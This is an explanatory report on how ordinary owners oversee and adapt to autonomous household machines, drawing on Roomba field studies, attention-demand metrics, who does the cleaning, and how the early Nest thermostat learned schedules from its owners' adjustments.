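# How Ordinary Owners Oversee, Work Around and Adapt to Autonomous Household Machines

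## Which household machines act on their own, and how have people been studied living with them?

An autonomous household machine is a home device that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, for minutes or days at a time, without step-by-step commands. Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar example. Others include robot lawn mowers, thermostats that learn a household's habits, and the mobile robots that companies have begun to sell as home assistants. Factories fence off their robots and put a qualified person in charge, but the owners of household machines usually have no training in supervising them, and a family can start using a robot vacuum by plugging in its charging dock and pressing a button.

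The American company iRobot began selling the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, in 2002, and researchers started visiting families who owned one a few years later. Much of the evidence on how untrained people live with a machine that moves around their home by itself still comes from five studies of Roomba owners, published between 2006 and 2013. Many current vacuums map the home, which the Roombas in those studies did not do, so the age of a finding matters.

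In this report, oversight is everything an owner does to check a machine's behaviour and to correct, limit or stop it. An intervention is any act by which a person changes what the machine is doing while it runs. A rescue means recovering a machine that is stuck, tangled, lost or out of power. Pre-cleaning is preparing the floor before each run, for example by picking up toys. A home modification is a lasting change made for the machine, such as cutting the tassels off a rug, which Roomba owners called "roombarization". A workaround is a routine, such as carrying the machine from room to room, that gets people the result they want despite something the machine cannot do. Attention demand is the share of a machine's running time during which it needs somebody's attention, so a vacuum that runs for an hour and needs six minutes of attention has an attention demand of one tenth.

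This help can hide a machine's weaknesses. If somebody has tied up every cable in a house, nobody there finds out that the vacuum gets tangled in cables. A masked failure is a weakness that goes unnoticed because people have removed the conditions that trigger it. Anthropomorphism is treating a machine as if it had intentions, feelings or a personality. Abandonment is lasting non-use of a machine, whether or not the household still has it.

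### Timers, remote controls and mixed cases

A plug-in timer that switches on a heater at six in the morning works with nobody present, but it falls outside the definition used here because it senses nothing and runs the heater even when the house is warm or empty. A remote-controlled car is also excluded, even if it carries a camera, because a person chooses every move. The robotics industry treats remote control similarly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Sources Methods WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025), which sets out the definitions behind the trade body's yearly statistics, classes a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. It defines a service robot as a robot that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. A learning thermostat is left out of robot statistics because it has no moving body, but it fits the definition used here because it measures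 the temperature, detects whether anyone is home and adjusts the heating for days without a command.

Many products are only partly autonomous. *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand* (Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, published online in December 2025) separates planning a chore, which means deciding when and where to do it, from carrying it out. A timer starts a robot vacuum on a fixed weekly schedule, but the machine cleans autonomously, and the owner still has to tidy up beforehand. The paper's list of automated chores includes lawn mowers, window-cleaning robots and smart thermostats. It also includes direct debits, which are not autonomous machines in the sense used here because they pay a bill every month without sensing anything.

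### How a robot vacuum covers a floor

An early Roomba drives forward until its front bumper touches something and closes a switch. It then backs off, turns and drives in a new direction until the next contact, occasionally spiralling or following a wall. Infrared sensors under the front edge bounce light off the floor. When no reflection comes back, as at the top of a staircase, the wheels stop and reverse. Some models came with small infrared units that close off a doorway with an invisible beam. When the battery runs low or the cleaning cycle ends, the machine searches for a signal from its charging dock and steers along it.

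The path between bounces is partly random by design. In an idealised model of random coverage, the share of the floor still untouched after a time *t* is roughly e^(−*wvt*/*A*), where *w* is the width of the brush, *v* the speed and *A* the area of the room. A brush 17 centimetres wide moving at 30 centimetres a second could cover a room of 20 square metres in about six and a half minutes if it made a perfect single pass. On a random path, it would leave 37% of the floor untouched after that time, about 10% after fifteen minutes and 1% after half an hour. So the machine needs more time and must go over many spots repeatedly. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, found that people in their Swiss households instead imagined the robot passing once over each spot and finishing sooner than they could themselves.

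A mapping vacuum continually estimates its own position. Sensors on the wheels measure how far it has travelled and in which direction, but the wheels slip on carpet, so the estimate drifts. The software corrects it by comparing readings from a laser scanner or camera with the map built so far and finding the position where the two match best. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping. The stored map and estimated position let the machine clean in parallel strips, record which parts it has covered, and resume where it stopped after recharging. In a phone app, the owner can view the map, select rooms and draw no-go zones, which the route planner treats as walls. Some models also use a forward-facing camera and image-recognition software to steer round a shoe or a cable before touching it. The manufacturer Narwal's *The Future of Robot Vacuum Technology in 2026* (2025) describes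 current machines as mapping rooms properly and avoiding everyday clutter with fewer stops, but this is a seller's claim rather than a measured result.

The two designs give owners different means of control. To keep a bump-and-turn vacuum out of a corner, the owner has to block the corner, pick up the machine or switch it off. The owner of a mapping vacuum can draw a line on an on-screen map days in advance, even when away from home, which is less work if the map is right.

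### The five Roomba studies

*Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (Forlizzi and DiSalvo, 2006) was the first of these studies, an ethnography of 14 households around Pittsburgh. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology followed with several more. *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) sought out people who were devoted to their machines. *Housewives or Technophiles* (Sung, Grinter and colleagues, 2008) used a survey to check whether patterns found in such small groups held among owners more widely. The group's largest field study, *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010), covered 30 Atlanta households that had never owned a robotic appliance. Fink and colleagues repeated its design in Switzerland, with newer Roombas, to see whether the results would hold there.

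| Study | Place | Sample | Length and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forlizzi and DiSalvo, 2006 | Pittsburgh area, US | 14 households | Ethnographic fieldwork in homes |
| Sung and colleagues, 2007 | US, UK, Finland, Austria | 30 enthusiasts from a Roomba forum | Interviews, 18 by phone and 12 by email, after a reading of 760 forum messages |
| Sung and colleagues, 2008 | 38 US states, plus three people in Canada | 379 owners | One online questionnaire |
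| Sung and colleagues, 2010 | Atlanta, US | 30 households, 48 adults | Six months; 149 home visits with interviews, floor plans, ratings and checklists |
| Fink and colleagues, 2013 | Lausanne area, Switzerland | Nine households, 30 people | Six months in 2011; 44 interviews, cleaning diaries, ratings |

In both six-month studies, the researchers first visited without a robot to learn how the household cleaned. About a week later they brought the Roomba and watched the family unpack it. They returned after two weeks, two months and six months. In Atlanta, each household drew a plan of its home on the first visit and coloured in the areas where it planned to run the robot, then marked on later visits where the robot had been. The Swiss households kept a diary of all their cleaning before most visits, recording 634 tasks, 193 of which involved the robot.

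### Four stages, and a novelty that wears off

Sung and colleagues sorted their Atlanta findings into four stages. In the first, pre-adoption, people form expectations before the machine arrives. All the households coloured in the whole indoor area of their floor plans, and they expected to go from vacuuming about once a week to vacuuming daily with hardly any effort. In the second stage, adoption, people use the machine for the first time. They let it run for about 15 minutes, followed it around and checked the dust bin. After that first run, their ratings of its intelligence and of their attachment to it rose significantly. Their ratings of its usefulness also rose, but not significantly.

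The next stage, adaptation, lasted about a month. Owners learn what the machine can and cannot do, change things in the house to suit it, and decide whether to keep using it. In the fourth stage, use and retention, those who continue settle into a routine. By then, one household that had planned to clean three floors ran its Roomba only in the busiest rooms, such as the living room and kitchen. This stage also covers what happens when the machine wears out and whether the household replaces it.

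Sung and colleagues based the four stages on older research into how people adopt technology, sorted their interview transcripts under those headings and then looked for patterns within each. The fit between the data and the stages is therefore weak evidence for the stages. The Swiss replication is a slightly stronger test, because Fink and colleagues had planned to build their own model and dropped the plan when their observations mostly agreed with the Atlanta one. Even so, the timing varied a good deal. Some Swiss households seemed to decide for or against the robot straight after first trying it, while others were still undecided after two months. Four of the nine used it occasionally for the whole six months without reaching a clear decision, and the framework has no obvious place for them. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for over time than as a general rule about how households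 behave.

The novelty effect is the extra interest and use a machine gets in its first weeks, which later fades. It appeared in Atlanta, where households filled in a checklist of activities. At two weeks most reported watching the Roomba for fun, and at six months hardly any did. One household ticked ten of the eleven activities at two weeks and none at the end of the study, not even cleaning. In Switzerland, fifteen people rated the robot's impact on the household at 4.2 out of 7 just after first using it and at 2.8 after six months.

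*Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009), the methods paper for the Atlanta study, recommends observing households for at least two months to see past the novelty effect, because habits changed much more before that point than after it. But the researchers chose to visit at two months because of an earlier classroom study, and they did not observe households between week two and month two, so the data don't show when in that interval habits settled. Some changes also came later. One household began using its Roomba regularly only in the fifth month, after taking it to a holiday cottage, and reports of technical trouble grew between the second month and the sixth. A study that ends once the novelty has worn off may record people's habits but miss the machine's later technical problems.

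Households may also clean more at the start of a study because being observed is new to them, so a later drop in robot use could partly reflect that novelty wearing off. In the Swiss households, the share of cleaning tasks that involved the *ordinary* vacuum cleaner fell from 17% before the robot came to 8% after six months. The robot may have taken over some of that work, but its use was falling too. Fink and colleagues suspect that the study itself had prompted extra vacuuming at the start.

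### What the samples can and cannot show

Participants in both six-month studies were given a robot vacuum rather than choosing and buying one. iRobot donated the Atlanta machines, which the participants kept, and supported the Swiss study. Getting a machine free affects the decision to keep it. The four occasional users in Switzerland all said they would not buy a Roomba, yet all wanted to keep the one they had. But people who have spent several hundred dollars have a reason to keep trying that volunteers lack, so it is hard to say which way the free machines biased the results overall.

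The volunteers were also unusual. In Atlanta, 46 of the 48 adults had a college or graduate degree, 14 of the 30 households earned more than $100,000 a year, and some people joined on the recommendation of friends already taking part. Fink and colleagues excluded people with no interest in having a robot. Even among these willing households, only three of nine made the robot a lasting part of their cleaning.

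Selection affects the 2007 interviews most. Sung and colleagues picked people whose forum posts already expressed a strong tie to their Roomba, including one who owned nine and had two more on the way. They say the findings may not hold for all owners. The later survey gives an idea of how much these enthusiasts differed from other owners. Of the 30 enthusiasts, 18 credited their Roomba with intentions, feelings or unique traits, while only 44 of the 379 people surveyed said they had given theirs a personality. The questions differed, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold difference.

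The survey has its own weaknesses. More than 90% of the answers came through the San Francisco pages of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, most of them within seven hours and in return for a $5 gift card. Some answers are a little hard to believe. For example, thirteen respondents reported owning Paro, a robotic seal designed for nursing homes. About four in five had owned a Roomba for a year or less, and 56 for no more than about a month, when it was still a novelty. People who had given up on their Roomba were largely absent, which Sung and colleagues call a critical gap. Their absence makes the Roomba look better than it would in a survey of everyone who had bought one.

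It is also hard to find out what people do when no researcher is present. The Atlanta team first asked participants to record events with a disposable camera or a scrapbook, but abandoned the idea after four households, only one of which had logged anything. Participants who had hardly used the robot felt guilty and tended to say they had used it, but could not give details. When the researchers asked at the end, none of them reported feeling obliged to use it, which is somewhat reassuring. When one woman's Roomba broke down and she asked the team for help, they told her to try fixing it herself first because they wanted to see how she coped. She was furious, and replied that they must have programmed every participant's robot to fail. Her reaction shows that being in a study can change how a person interprets a breakdown.

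The Swiss diaries worked better, though they also recorded only what people chose to write down, and keeping a diary may have made people clean more. Family members filled in their ratings in front of one another. The ratings of emotional attachment were useless because the two interviewers had explained the term differently.

Studies this small provide good evidence of what people do and in what order. A behaviour found independently in Atlanta and Lausanne is probably real and probably not rare, but the studies are too small to show how common it is. Three adopters in nine households is compatible with a wide range of true adoption rates, and neither six-month study had a comparison group. The survey is large enough to give meaningful percentages, but its respondents were young, technically minded people, most of whom had just got their machine.

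### Ownership and research today

By the time of the 2008 survey, anecdotal reports put the number of Roomba users worldwide at more than two million after about five years. In 2024 alone, close to 20.1 million consumer service robots were sold, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). That was 11% more than the year before, and 97% of the robots were for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning and lawn mowing. The federation's *Service robots see global growth boom* reports that sales by European and Asia-Pacific companies each rose by 16%, while sales by companies from the Americas fell by 1% as they lost ground in robot vacuums. The federation warns that these figures come from a sample and are not projected to the whole industry, so the true total is probably higher. It published its next service-robot report in September 2026.

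The sales figures show that these are mass-market products, but not what share of homes has a working one. Some buyers are replacing a broken machine, some own several (71 of the 379 people in the 2008 survey did), and some machines sit unused.

Research has grown much more slowly. The closest recent counterpart to the Roomba studies is by Vrain and colleagues, who followed ten British households for 15 to 18 months, before, during and a year after the arrival of a robot vacuum. Besides diaries and interviews, they used logs from the vacuum's app and smart plugs that measured its electricity use, which the earlier teams did not have. During the trial, the households' floors were cleaned 32% more often. Total cleaning time, including the robot's, rose by 189%, while people's own cleaning time fell by 45%. A year later, most households had kept the longer cleaning times but cleaned less often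 than during the trial. The study is about time and energy, and it covers supervision mainly as another use of the household's time. Vrain and colleagues say that few studies of home automation track real users over time.

Most other recent fieldwork concerns social robots, which talk to people and do no housework, and much of it is brief. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) put a mobile robot with a stored map of the home into eight households for four days to deliver reminders. They note that families' interaction with a robot generally starts to decline soon after it arrives, and four days is too short to see that happen. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a randomised trial of a penguin-shaped desktop robot with autistic children, ran for eight weeks, about the minimum that the Atlanta team recommended. Dutiful participants also remain a concern.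 In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), seven of ten families said the robot had fitted naturally into their day, but the researchers suspect that some parents pressed their children to use it because they were in a study.

In a much longer-term project, *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen went back in 2025 to 19 families who had hosted a children's reading robot in 2021 and asked what had become of it. The same design could be repeated with vacuums and mowers at modest cost. For machines that do physical work, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) argues for long deployments because they expose reliability gaps and upkeep that short trials rarely catch. It recommends that teams log every missed docking and dropped connection from the start, and how long each recovery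 takes. None of the five Roomba studies kept such a log.

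## What do owners watch for, when do they step in, and who does it?

In Switzerland, Fink and colleagues gave households no instructions on how to use the Roomba, so people had to decide for themselves what to check. All nine households examined the machine, most of them before switching it on. They turned it over, touched the brushes and wheels, and found the sensors and the front bumper. When it started to move, most people stepped back. They let it run into a foot, and knelt to touch it with their hands only after seeing that nothing bad happened. Some picked it up mid-run to see how it would react, and others put it on a table to find out whether it would drive off the edge.

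The first runs in Atlanta were similar. People took the robot to staircases and door thresholds, where they expected it to have trouble. Parents put their own feet under it to check that it was safe, and all 16 households with pets ran it with the animal in the room and watched what happened. Sung and colleagues describe an owner with a chemically treated concrete floor who looked closely for scratches from the brush.

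### Safety is easier to test than cleaning

Most of these tests were about damage and injury, and they gave results within seconds. They were sensible. The table-edge test, for instance, checks the same downward-facing sensors that stop the machine at the top of the stairs. But the results apply to a new, clean machine. In the 2007 interviews, owners told Sung and colleagues that fine dust could interfere with the sensors, so a robot that stops at the edge on its first day may need regular cleaning to keep doing so.

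Cleaning quality is harder to test. When the Atlanta households checked the dust bin, most found more dirt and pet hair than they had expected. In the 2008 survey by Sung and colleagues, 141 of the 379 owners said they had played or experimented with their Roomba, for example by placing dirt in front of it, kicking it or chasing pets with it. One experiment used a wall of mirrors to confuse its sensors.

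A full bin shows that the robot picks up dirt, but not how much is still on the floor. In the idealised model of random coverage, a first run of 15 minutes would leave about 47% of a 60-square-metre home untouched. The bin could easily be full by then, especially if the robot had just been under a bed that nobody had vacuumed for months. Putting dirt in front of the robot has a similar weakness, because it tests the suction and brushes but not whether the robot would have found that spot by itself.

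People also looked for different things depending on how they used the machine. At every visit in Switzerland, men rated the vacuum's intelligence higher than women did. The averages were 4.5 and 3.4 out of 7, but with only 15 people the difference was not statistically significant. The men tended to mention its ability to detect stairs and obstacles and recharge itself. The women, who ran it most, mentioned dirt it had missed. Someone who judges a vacuum by its obstacle avoidance can be satisfied with a run that leaves dirt behind.

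### From following the robot to finding it stuck

At first, owners supervised by staying close. Atlanta families followed the robot around the house, and none of the Swiss participants would leave home while it was running. Some tried to direct it by speaking and pointing, for instance at crumbs it had passed, though the Roomba could not respond to either.

In the early weeks, Roombas in Atlanta broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Owners were more forgiving at this stage because they thought the robot was still learning about its surroundings. They were mistaken, because a machine without a map would have hit the same mirror a month later. But they also took steps to prevent a repeat.

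Rescuing a stuck robot vacuum was a new household chore. The enthusiasts interviewed in 2007 described Roombas stuck under chairs or trapped in the bathroom, and some watched the machine so they could free it quickly. Many didn't seem to mind. They enjoyed guessing whether the robot would get past an obstacle, and some said they felt sorry for it when it got stuck. Watching for fun was common among less devoted owners too. In the 2008 survey, 276 of the 379 people had done it. So not all the time people spend watching a robot vacuum is a burden, at least while the machine is new.

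One Swiss participant, a 40-year-old man who lived alone, ran his robot while he was at work instead of watching it. In the first days he often came home to find it stuck, worked out the cause and fixed that spot. After a week or so it could usually finish by itself, and he kept using it every day. This method means some failed runs at the start, and it would be a poor choice in a home where the robot could break something valuable, but it let him learn where the robot got stuck instead of guessing.

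By the sixth month, most households that still used their robots regularly started them as they left in the morning, after meals or before bed. They had largely stopped watching the robots run, and now supervised them by preparing the floor beforehand and checking the result afterwards.

Owners also decided in advance where to let the robot run. In the Swiss diaries, 35% of sessions with the ordinary vacuum cleaner took place in the bathroom, compared with 2% of the robot's runs, because people feared that wet patches would damage the robot. They used the robot more than the ordinary vacuum in the kitchen (35% against 17%) and the living room (28% against 10%). A 71-year-old woman kept her robot in the kitchen so that it would not mark her Persian carpets.

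In the 2008 survey, 243 people said they still did some vacuuming by hand, either to deal quickly with a small mess or to clean more deeply. They mentioned corners, edges, stairs and pet hair. The 45 who always vacuumed by hand rated their satisfaction with the Roomba at 3.63 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who rarely did. The extra work may have made them less satisfied, but people who were dissatisfied from the start may also have been quicker to vacuum by hand.

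### Why stepping in could make the cleaning worse

Of the 193 robot uses in the Swiss diaries, 141 had a usable duration, and a third of these lasted 15 minutes or less. Fink and colleagues attribute these short runs to people stopping the robot by hand instead of letting it finish and return to its dock.

In her doctoral thesis on the same nine households, *Dynamics of Human-Robot Interaction in Domestic Environments*, Julia Fink (2014) writes that most participants wanted the robot to clean a particular area, such as the floor around the dining table, as quickly as they could have done it themselves. When the researchers asked them before the first run to draw the route they expected it to take, several imagined it finishing one room before starting the next and staying longer where there was more dirt. But the robot's dirt detection worked poorly. It soon moved away, leaving crumbs behind,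 and people concluded that it couldn't do the job.

Some households got better results by pulling the chairs out of the way and leaving the robot around the table for half an hour instead of two minutes. In the coverage model, about 74% of a 20-square-metre floor would be untouched after two minutes, and about 1% after thirty. Two minutes is plenty for a person with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, who can see the crumbs and go straight to them, but the robot needs much longer because it reaches them by chance.

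*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) separates how effective a robot is at the moment from how effective it is over the whole task. The paper's example is a robot that is quickly getting closer to its target but driving into a dead end, so it looks effective even though it will soon have to turn back. An early Roomba has the opposite problem. Its path looks hopeless from minute to minute even when it will eventually cover most of the room, so an owner who judges it by what it is doing now will stop it too soon.

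The figures for early stopping are uncertain. The thesis reports that 20% of runs were short, compared with a third in the article, and gives an average of about 33 minutes. The difference may come partly from rounding, since people filling in a diary are likely to write down exactly 15 minutes. The article counts those runs as short, but the table in the thesis includes only runs of less than 15 minutes. Many durations were also estimates, because somebody who starts the robot and goes out doesn't know when it stopped. Some short runs may also have been intended, since these Roombas had a button for cleaning a single spot, such as the crumbs after breakfast. It seems safe to say that early stopping was common in these homes, but not that it spoiled a third of all runs.

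Fink and colleagues found that people who did not trust the robot were unwilling to leave the room, or the house, while it was on. One mother ran it only when she was in because she disliked the idea of coming home to a surprise. She had some reason for caution, since on its first run the robot had got caught in a large houseplant and damaged a leaf. But staying at home meant putting up with the noise, which almost everyone in the study found annoying, and seeing the crumbs the robot missed.

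Fink suggests running a robot vacuum when nobody is at home, partly because nobody will then be there to interrupt it. This is good advice for a machine that rarely gets stuck. Otherwise it depends on whether the owner would have rescued the robot or stopped it early. Suppose a robot gets stuck after 28 minutes in a 60-square-metre home. In the same idealised model, about 24% of the floor is still untouched. If somebody frees the robot and it runs for another 28 minutes, the untouched share falls to about 6%. Stopping it early instead reduces its cleaning time. Owners who stay at home can do both, and the evidence from Switzerland is that many stopped their robots too often.

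But learning to leave the robot alone did not guarantee that people would keep it. Fink names three households that tried different ways of using it to get better results. Two adopted it for good and the third gave it up.

### Brushes, bins and filters

The machine itself also needs cleaning. Most of the enthusiasts whom Sung and colleagues interviewed in 2007 spent about 15 minutes on the brushes, bin and motor most times they used their Roomba. It was the only part of owning one they complained about, though they all preferred it to vacuuming by hand. They also said that cleaning with a Roomba took longer overall than with an ordinary vacuum because they had to move it from room to room, although they could do it in smaller chunks.

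Fifteen minutes may be too high for a typical owner, since people who are fond of a robot probably take better care of it. Less devoted owners also found this upkeep a nuisance. Swiss participants consistently rated the Roomba very easy to use, and almost the only changes they wanted were to how they emptied the bin and cleaned the brushes.

In Atlanta, robots increasingly failed to start or to return to the dock, and Sung and colleagues attribute many of these errors to poor maintenance. Because the robot can run with nobody present, it is easy to forget that it needs looking after. Some owners therefore left its plastic cleaning tool next to their house keys, computer equipment or kitchen appliances as a reminder. People who hid the robot behind a sofa or in a spare room because they didn't want a vacuum cleaner on show tended to forget about it altogether. One household kept it under a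 table by the front door, where visitors would hardly notice it but the family would see it on the way out and remember to switch it on.

### How much attention does a robot vacuum take?

To measure this, Olsen and Goodrich begin with what they call neglect tolerance: how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Their illustration is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits. The more obstacles there are per square metre, the sooner it needs help. They then define attention demand as

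attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + time the robot can be left alone)

Attention demand is a fraction between zero and one. It is close to one for a remote-controlled vehicle, which needs constant steering. Subtracting the attention demand from one gives the user's free time.

A hypothetical robot vacuum that needs two minutes of rescue after every 28 minutes alone has an attention demand of 2 / (2 + 28), or 6.7%. That is four minutes in an hour, but the formula covers only the time when the robot is working. If the owner also spends five minutes clearing the floor beforehand and 15 minutes cleaning the brushes afterwards, the total is 24 minutes, which is within the 20 to 30 minutes that the Swiss households usually spent vacuuming by hand.

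The result depends on the example's assumptions, and brush cleaning matters much more than rescues. If the owner cleans the brushes after every fifth run, that work averages three minutes per run instead of 15, and the total falls to 12 minutes. But people tend to run a robot more often than they would vacuum. In the 2008 survey, the number who cleaned daily or every other day rose from 76 before they had a Roomba to 112 afterwards. At 12 minutes each, five runs a week take an hour of the owner's time, which is more than one weekly session by hand, though the floor should also be cleaner. The robot compares better in homes where vacuuming by hand takes a long time. According to the thesis, 27% of sessions with the ordinary vacuum took an hour or longer.

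Time spent watching the robot can outweigh all of this. Olsen and Goodrich count mental effort as interaction, along with pressing buttons, and admit that it is hard to tell from outside whether somebody is attending to a robot or daydreaming. If an uneasy owner watches for the whole hour, the attention demand is close to 100%, and the total comes to 80 minutes with the same preparation and cleaning, so the owner would be better off sweeping by hand.

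Attention demand therefore depends on the owner as well as the machine. Researchers can measure neglect tolerance by timing how long the robot works acceptably on a set task by itself, or by recording how long real users leave it alone before stepping in. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the second method gives a shorter time when users distrust the robot, because they intervene much sooner. If the owner in the example checked the robot for two minutes after every eight minutes alone, the attention demand would be 20% instead of 6.7%.

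The measure also gives odd results if the work between runs is left out. Olsen and Goodrich estimate how many robots one person can operate at once by dividing one by the attention demand, which gives 15 vacuums in the example. Cleaning their brushes, at 15 minutes per vacuum, would take nearly four hours.

None of the Roomba researchers measured attention demand directly. In a more recent study by Vrain and colleagues, the time British households spent cleaning fell by almost half. If the households counted preparing for the robots and rescuing them as part of that time, the robots saved far more work than they created.

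Phone apps should reduce some kinds of supervision more than others. With an alert for when the robot gets stuck, nobody has to keep checking on it, and a map of the area covered is much better evidence of a complete run than a full dust bin. But an alert can report only problems the software detects. Olsen and Goodrich noticed in their experiments that users often saw a robot heading into a dead end and stepped in before the robot registered a problem. Similarly, a vacuum with a worn brush could cover the whole floor and show a complete map but leave most of the dirt behind. And an owner who is at work when the alert arrives can't pull a sock out of the brushes, so the alert doesn't get the robot moving any sooner.

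### Who does the work?

The studies disagree about whether a robot vacuum changes who cleans. The Swiss diaries are the most detailed record, and Fink breaks them down by user.

| Who did it | Ordinary vacuum cleaner | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 75% | 67% |
| Men and boys | 14% | 23% |
| Children and teenagers of either sex | 21% | 10% |
| Cleaning services | 20% | 1% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because the groups overlap and some entries list nobody. Excluding cleaning services, women and girls did about 69% of the households' ordinary vacuuming and 67% of the robot runs, which is practically no change. The robot appears to have shifted some of the work from women to men only because the 75% for women includes paid cleaners.

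The increase among men is also doubtful. Their 23% amounts to about 41 runs, and the man who lived alone could account for most of them, since he used his robot every day and the diaries covered roughly five weeks with the robot in each home. His runs don't show a man taking over cleaning from someone else. After about two months, all the other men had stopped using the robot except one husband, who had already helped with the cleaning before it came. One mother explained that her husband didn't use the Roomba because it was a vacuum cleaner and he never vacuumed.

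In the 2008 survey, by contrast, almost equal numbers of women and men (139 and 132) said they were the main user of their Roomba. Of the 89 men who ran the robot in a shared home, only 27 had been responsible for the vacuuming before. The other 62, or 70%, had apparently taken over the job from someone else. Sung and colleagues suggest that the Roomba may lead men and women to swap the task.

That conclusion needs some caution. The survey had one respondent per household, who was likely to be the person who used the Roomba. If women who ran the robots were less inclined than men to fill in a survey about them, the results would look balanced even if women did more of the work. Men may also describe themselves as the main user because they bought the machine and set it up. About half of the respondents had owned their Roomba for six months or less, so some of the men may have been in the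 same early phase that ended after two months in Switzerland.

Differences between the owners could also explain part of the disagreement. Many people in the survey had bought a Roomba because they liked new technology, while the Swiss families received theirs for a study. A man who chooses a robot himself may well take over the vacuuming, whereas giving one to a family may do little to change who vacuums.

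The only study with a comparison group found a change, but the study was tiny. Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University gave three families a Roomba and three a light stick vacuum. *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*, a post about her 2007 paper by the design consultancy Experientia, reports that more family members cleaned in the homes that got a Roomba, but not in those that got a stick vacuum. The comparison makes it less likely that the families shared the work simply because they had a new appliance or a researcher visiting. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021) notes that two of the three Roomba families had got rid of their old vacuum cleaner by the end of the study. With only three families in each group, the study can show that a robot sometimes brings more people into the cleaning, but not how often.

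In a few homes, children are a clearer case of new people taking over. In three of the 15 Atlanta households with children, they became the main operators: a boy of 10, a boy of 11, and two sisters aged 9 and 12. They ran the robot, emptied its bin and changed its filters. They had taught themselves from the manual and knew the procedure better than their parents.

Children in Switzerland did not stay involved as long. Younger children helped during the first runs by sweeping crumbs into the robot's path or lifting a bathroom mat out of its way, but soon stopped, and teenagers lost interest after one try. Some parents wished their children would play with the robot less and let it clean. Children did a smaller share of the robot runs than of the ordinary vacuuming, but the robot ran so much more often that they probably used it more times in total than the ordinary vacuum. When a child does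 take charge, the arrangement depends on that child staying interested, and the Atlanta study ended after six months, so it can't show whether that interest lasts longer.

With newer machines, the person in charge may be the one who likes technology. Schneiders and colleagues interviewed 27 people in 24 Danish households that owned robot vacuums, vacuum-mop hybrids or robot mowers. In 21 of the homes, they interviewed only one person, who claimed main responsibility for the robots. Only five of the 27 interviewees were women, so at least 16 of those 21 people were men. The figures can't be generalized to all Danish homes because the researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, which probably attract hobbyists, and several households had built their own add-ons with small computers.

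They do raise the question of what "responsible for the robot" means. Schneiders and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Verne documented life with a robot mower and found less manual gardening but more engineering and electrical work. A household might well give such jobs to the person who enjoys them. A man could then truthfully say he was in charge of the robot vacuum because he had installed the app and set the schedule, while a woman in the same home picked up the toys before each run and vacuumed the corners afterwards. To find out who does the work, researchers would have to ask about each task separately.

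## How do people supervise thermostats and smart homes whose decisions they cannot watch?

A thermostat is harder to supervise than a robot vacuum, which its owner can follow around and see miss the crumbs. The thermostat switches the heating or air conditioning on and off, often at night or when the house is empty, and rooms warm and cool so slowly that nobody sees a decision happen. People mostly find out what it has done when they feel too hot or too cold, check a record in an app, or open the energy bill.

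### How a thermostat learns a schedule

A programmable thermostat follows a schedule of target temperatures, called setpoints, that someone has entered, while a learning thermostat creates the schedule itself. The Nest was the first learning thermostat to reach the American mass market. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when a standard programmable model cost $30 to $40. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) studied people who had bought the original Nest.

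That version had two automatic features. Auto-Schedule recorded the temperature changes people made, built a first schedule from them in about a week, and revised it with each new adjustment. Auto-Away used a motion sensor in the wall unit. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat treated the home as empty and switched to an economy temperature the owner had chosen. Owners could edit the schedule on the wall unit or in an app, and could turn off either feature.

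Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012, and ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. In 18 of the 19 homes, a man was in charge of the thermostat, and most participants were technically skilled. If they had trouble following what the thermostat was doing, other owners would probably have more. But enthusiasts also fiddle more with a new device, which gives it more confusing data to learn from.

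In the paper, nine participants said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning did not work well. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or rarely changed the temperature.

### How one warm evening becomes a habit

The thermostat recorded what people did but not why. One man lowered the temperature for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked hot weather, and the thermostat then repeated the change every day. In February he had told Yang and Newman that his Nest worked well, but by August he was thinking of taking it off the wall.

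Nest did not publish its algorithm, but a simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the thermostat copies every adjustment into the schedule and repeats it at the same time the next day. It is summer, and the household normally likes the air conditioning at 25 °C in the evening.

| Day | What happens | Evening schedule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | The owner sets 25 °C at six o'clock | 25 °C at six |
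| Friday | A guest feels hot, so the owner sets 22 °C at six | 22 °C at six |
| Saturday | The guest has left, but the house cools to 22 °C at six; the owner feels cold and sets 25 °C at seven | 22 °C at six, 25 °C at seven |
| Sunday | The house cools at six and warms up again from seven; nobody touches the thermostat | No change |

The owner's correction on Saturday added a second entry to the schedule but left Friday's exception in place. The house is therefore cooled needlessly for an hour every evening, and the cooling ends at about the time somebody would start to notice. To get rid of it, the owner has to open the schedule and delete the six o'clock entry.

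Some of the real schedules were similarly cluttered. One participant thought his was far more detailed than it needed to be, and another cleared out entries to stop the thermostat constantly making small changes. A man in Michigan found a learned schedule three days after installing his Nest, decided after another three days that it was no good, and rewrote it. A software designer in Minnesota spent the first week adjusting the temperature all the time because it was fun. When he saw that the resulting schedule was "all over the map", he erased it and worked around the problem by making no more than three changes a day, so that the thermostat would learn something sensible. After he later deleted some leftover temporary changes, the thermostat stopped learning from him altogether, which he assumed was probably his own fault.

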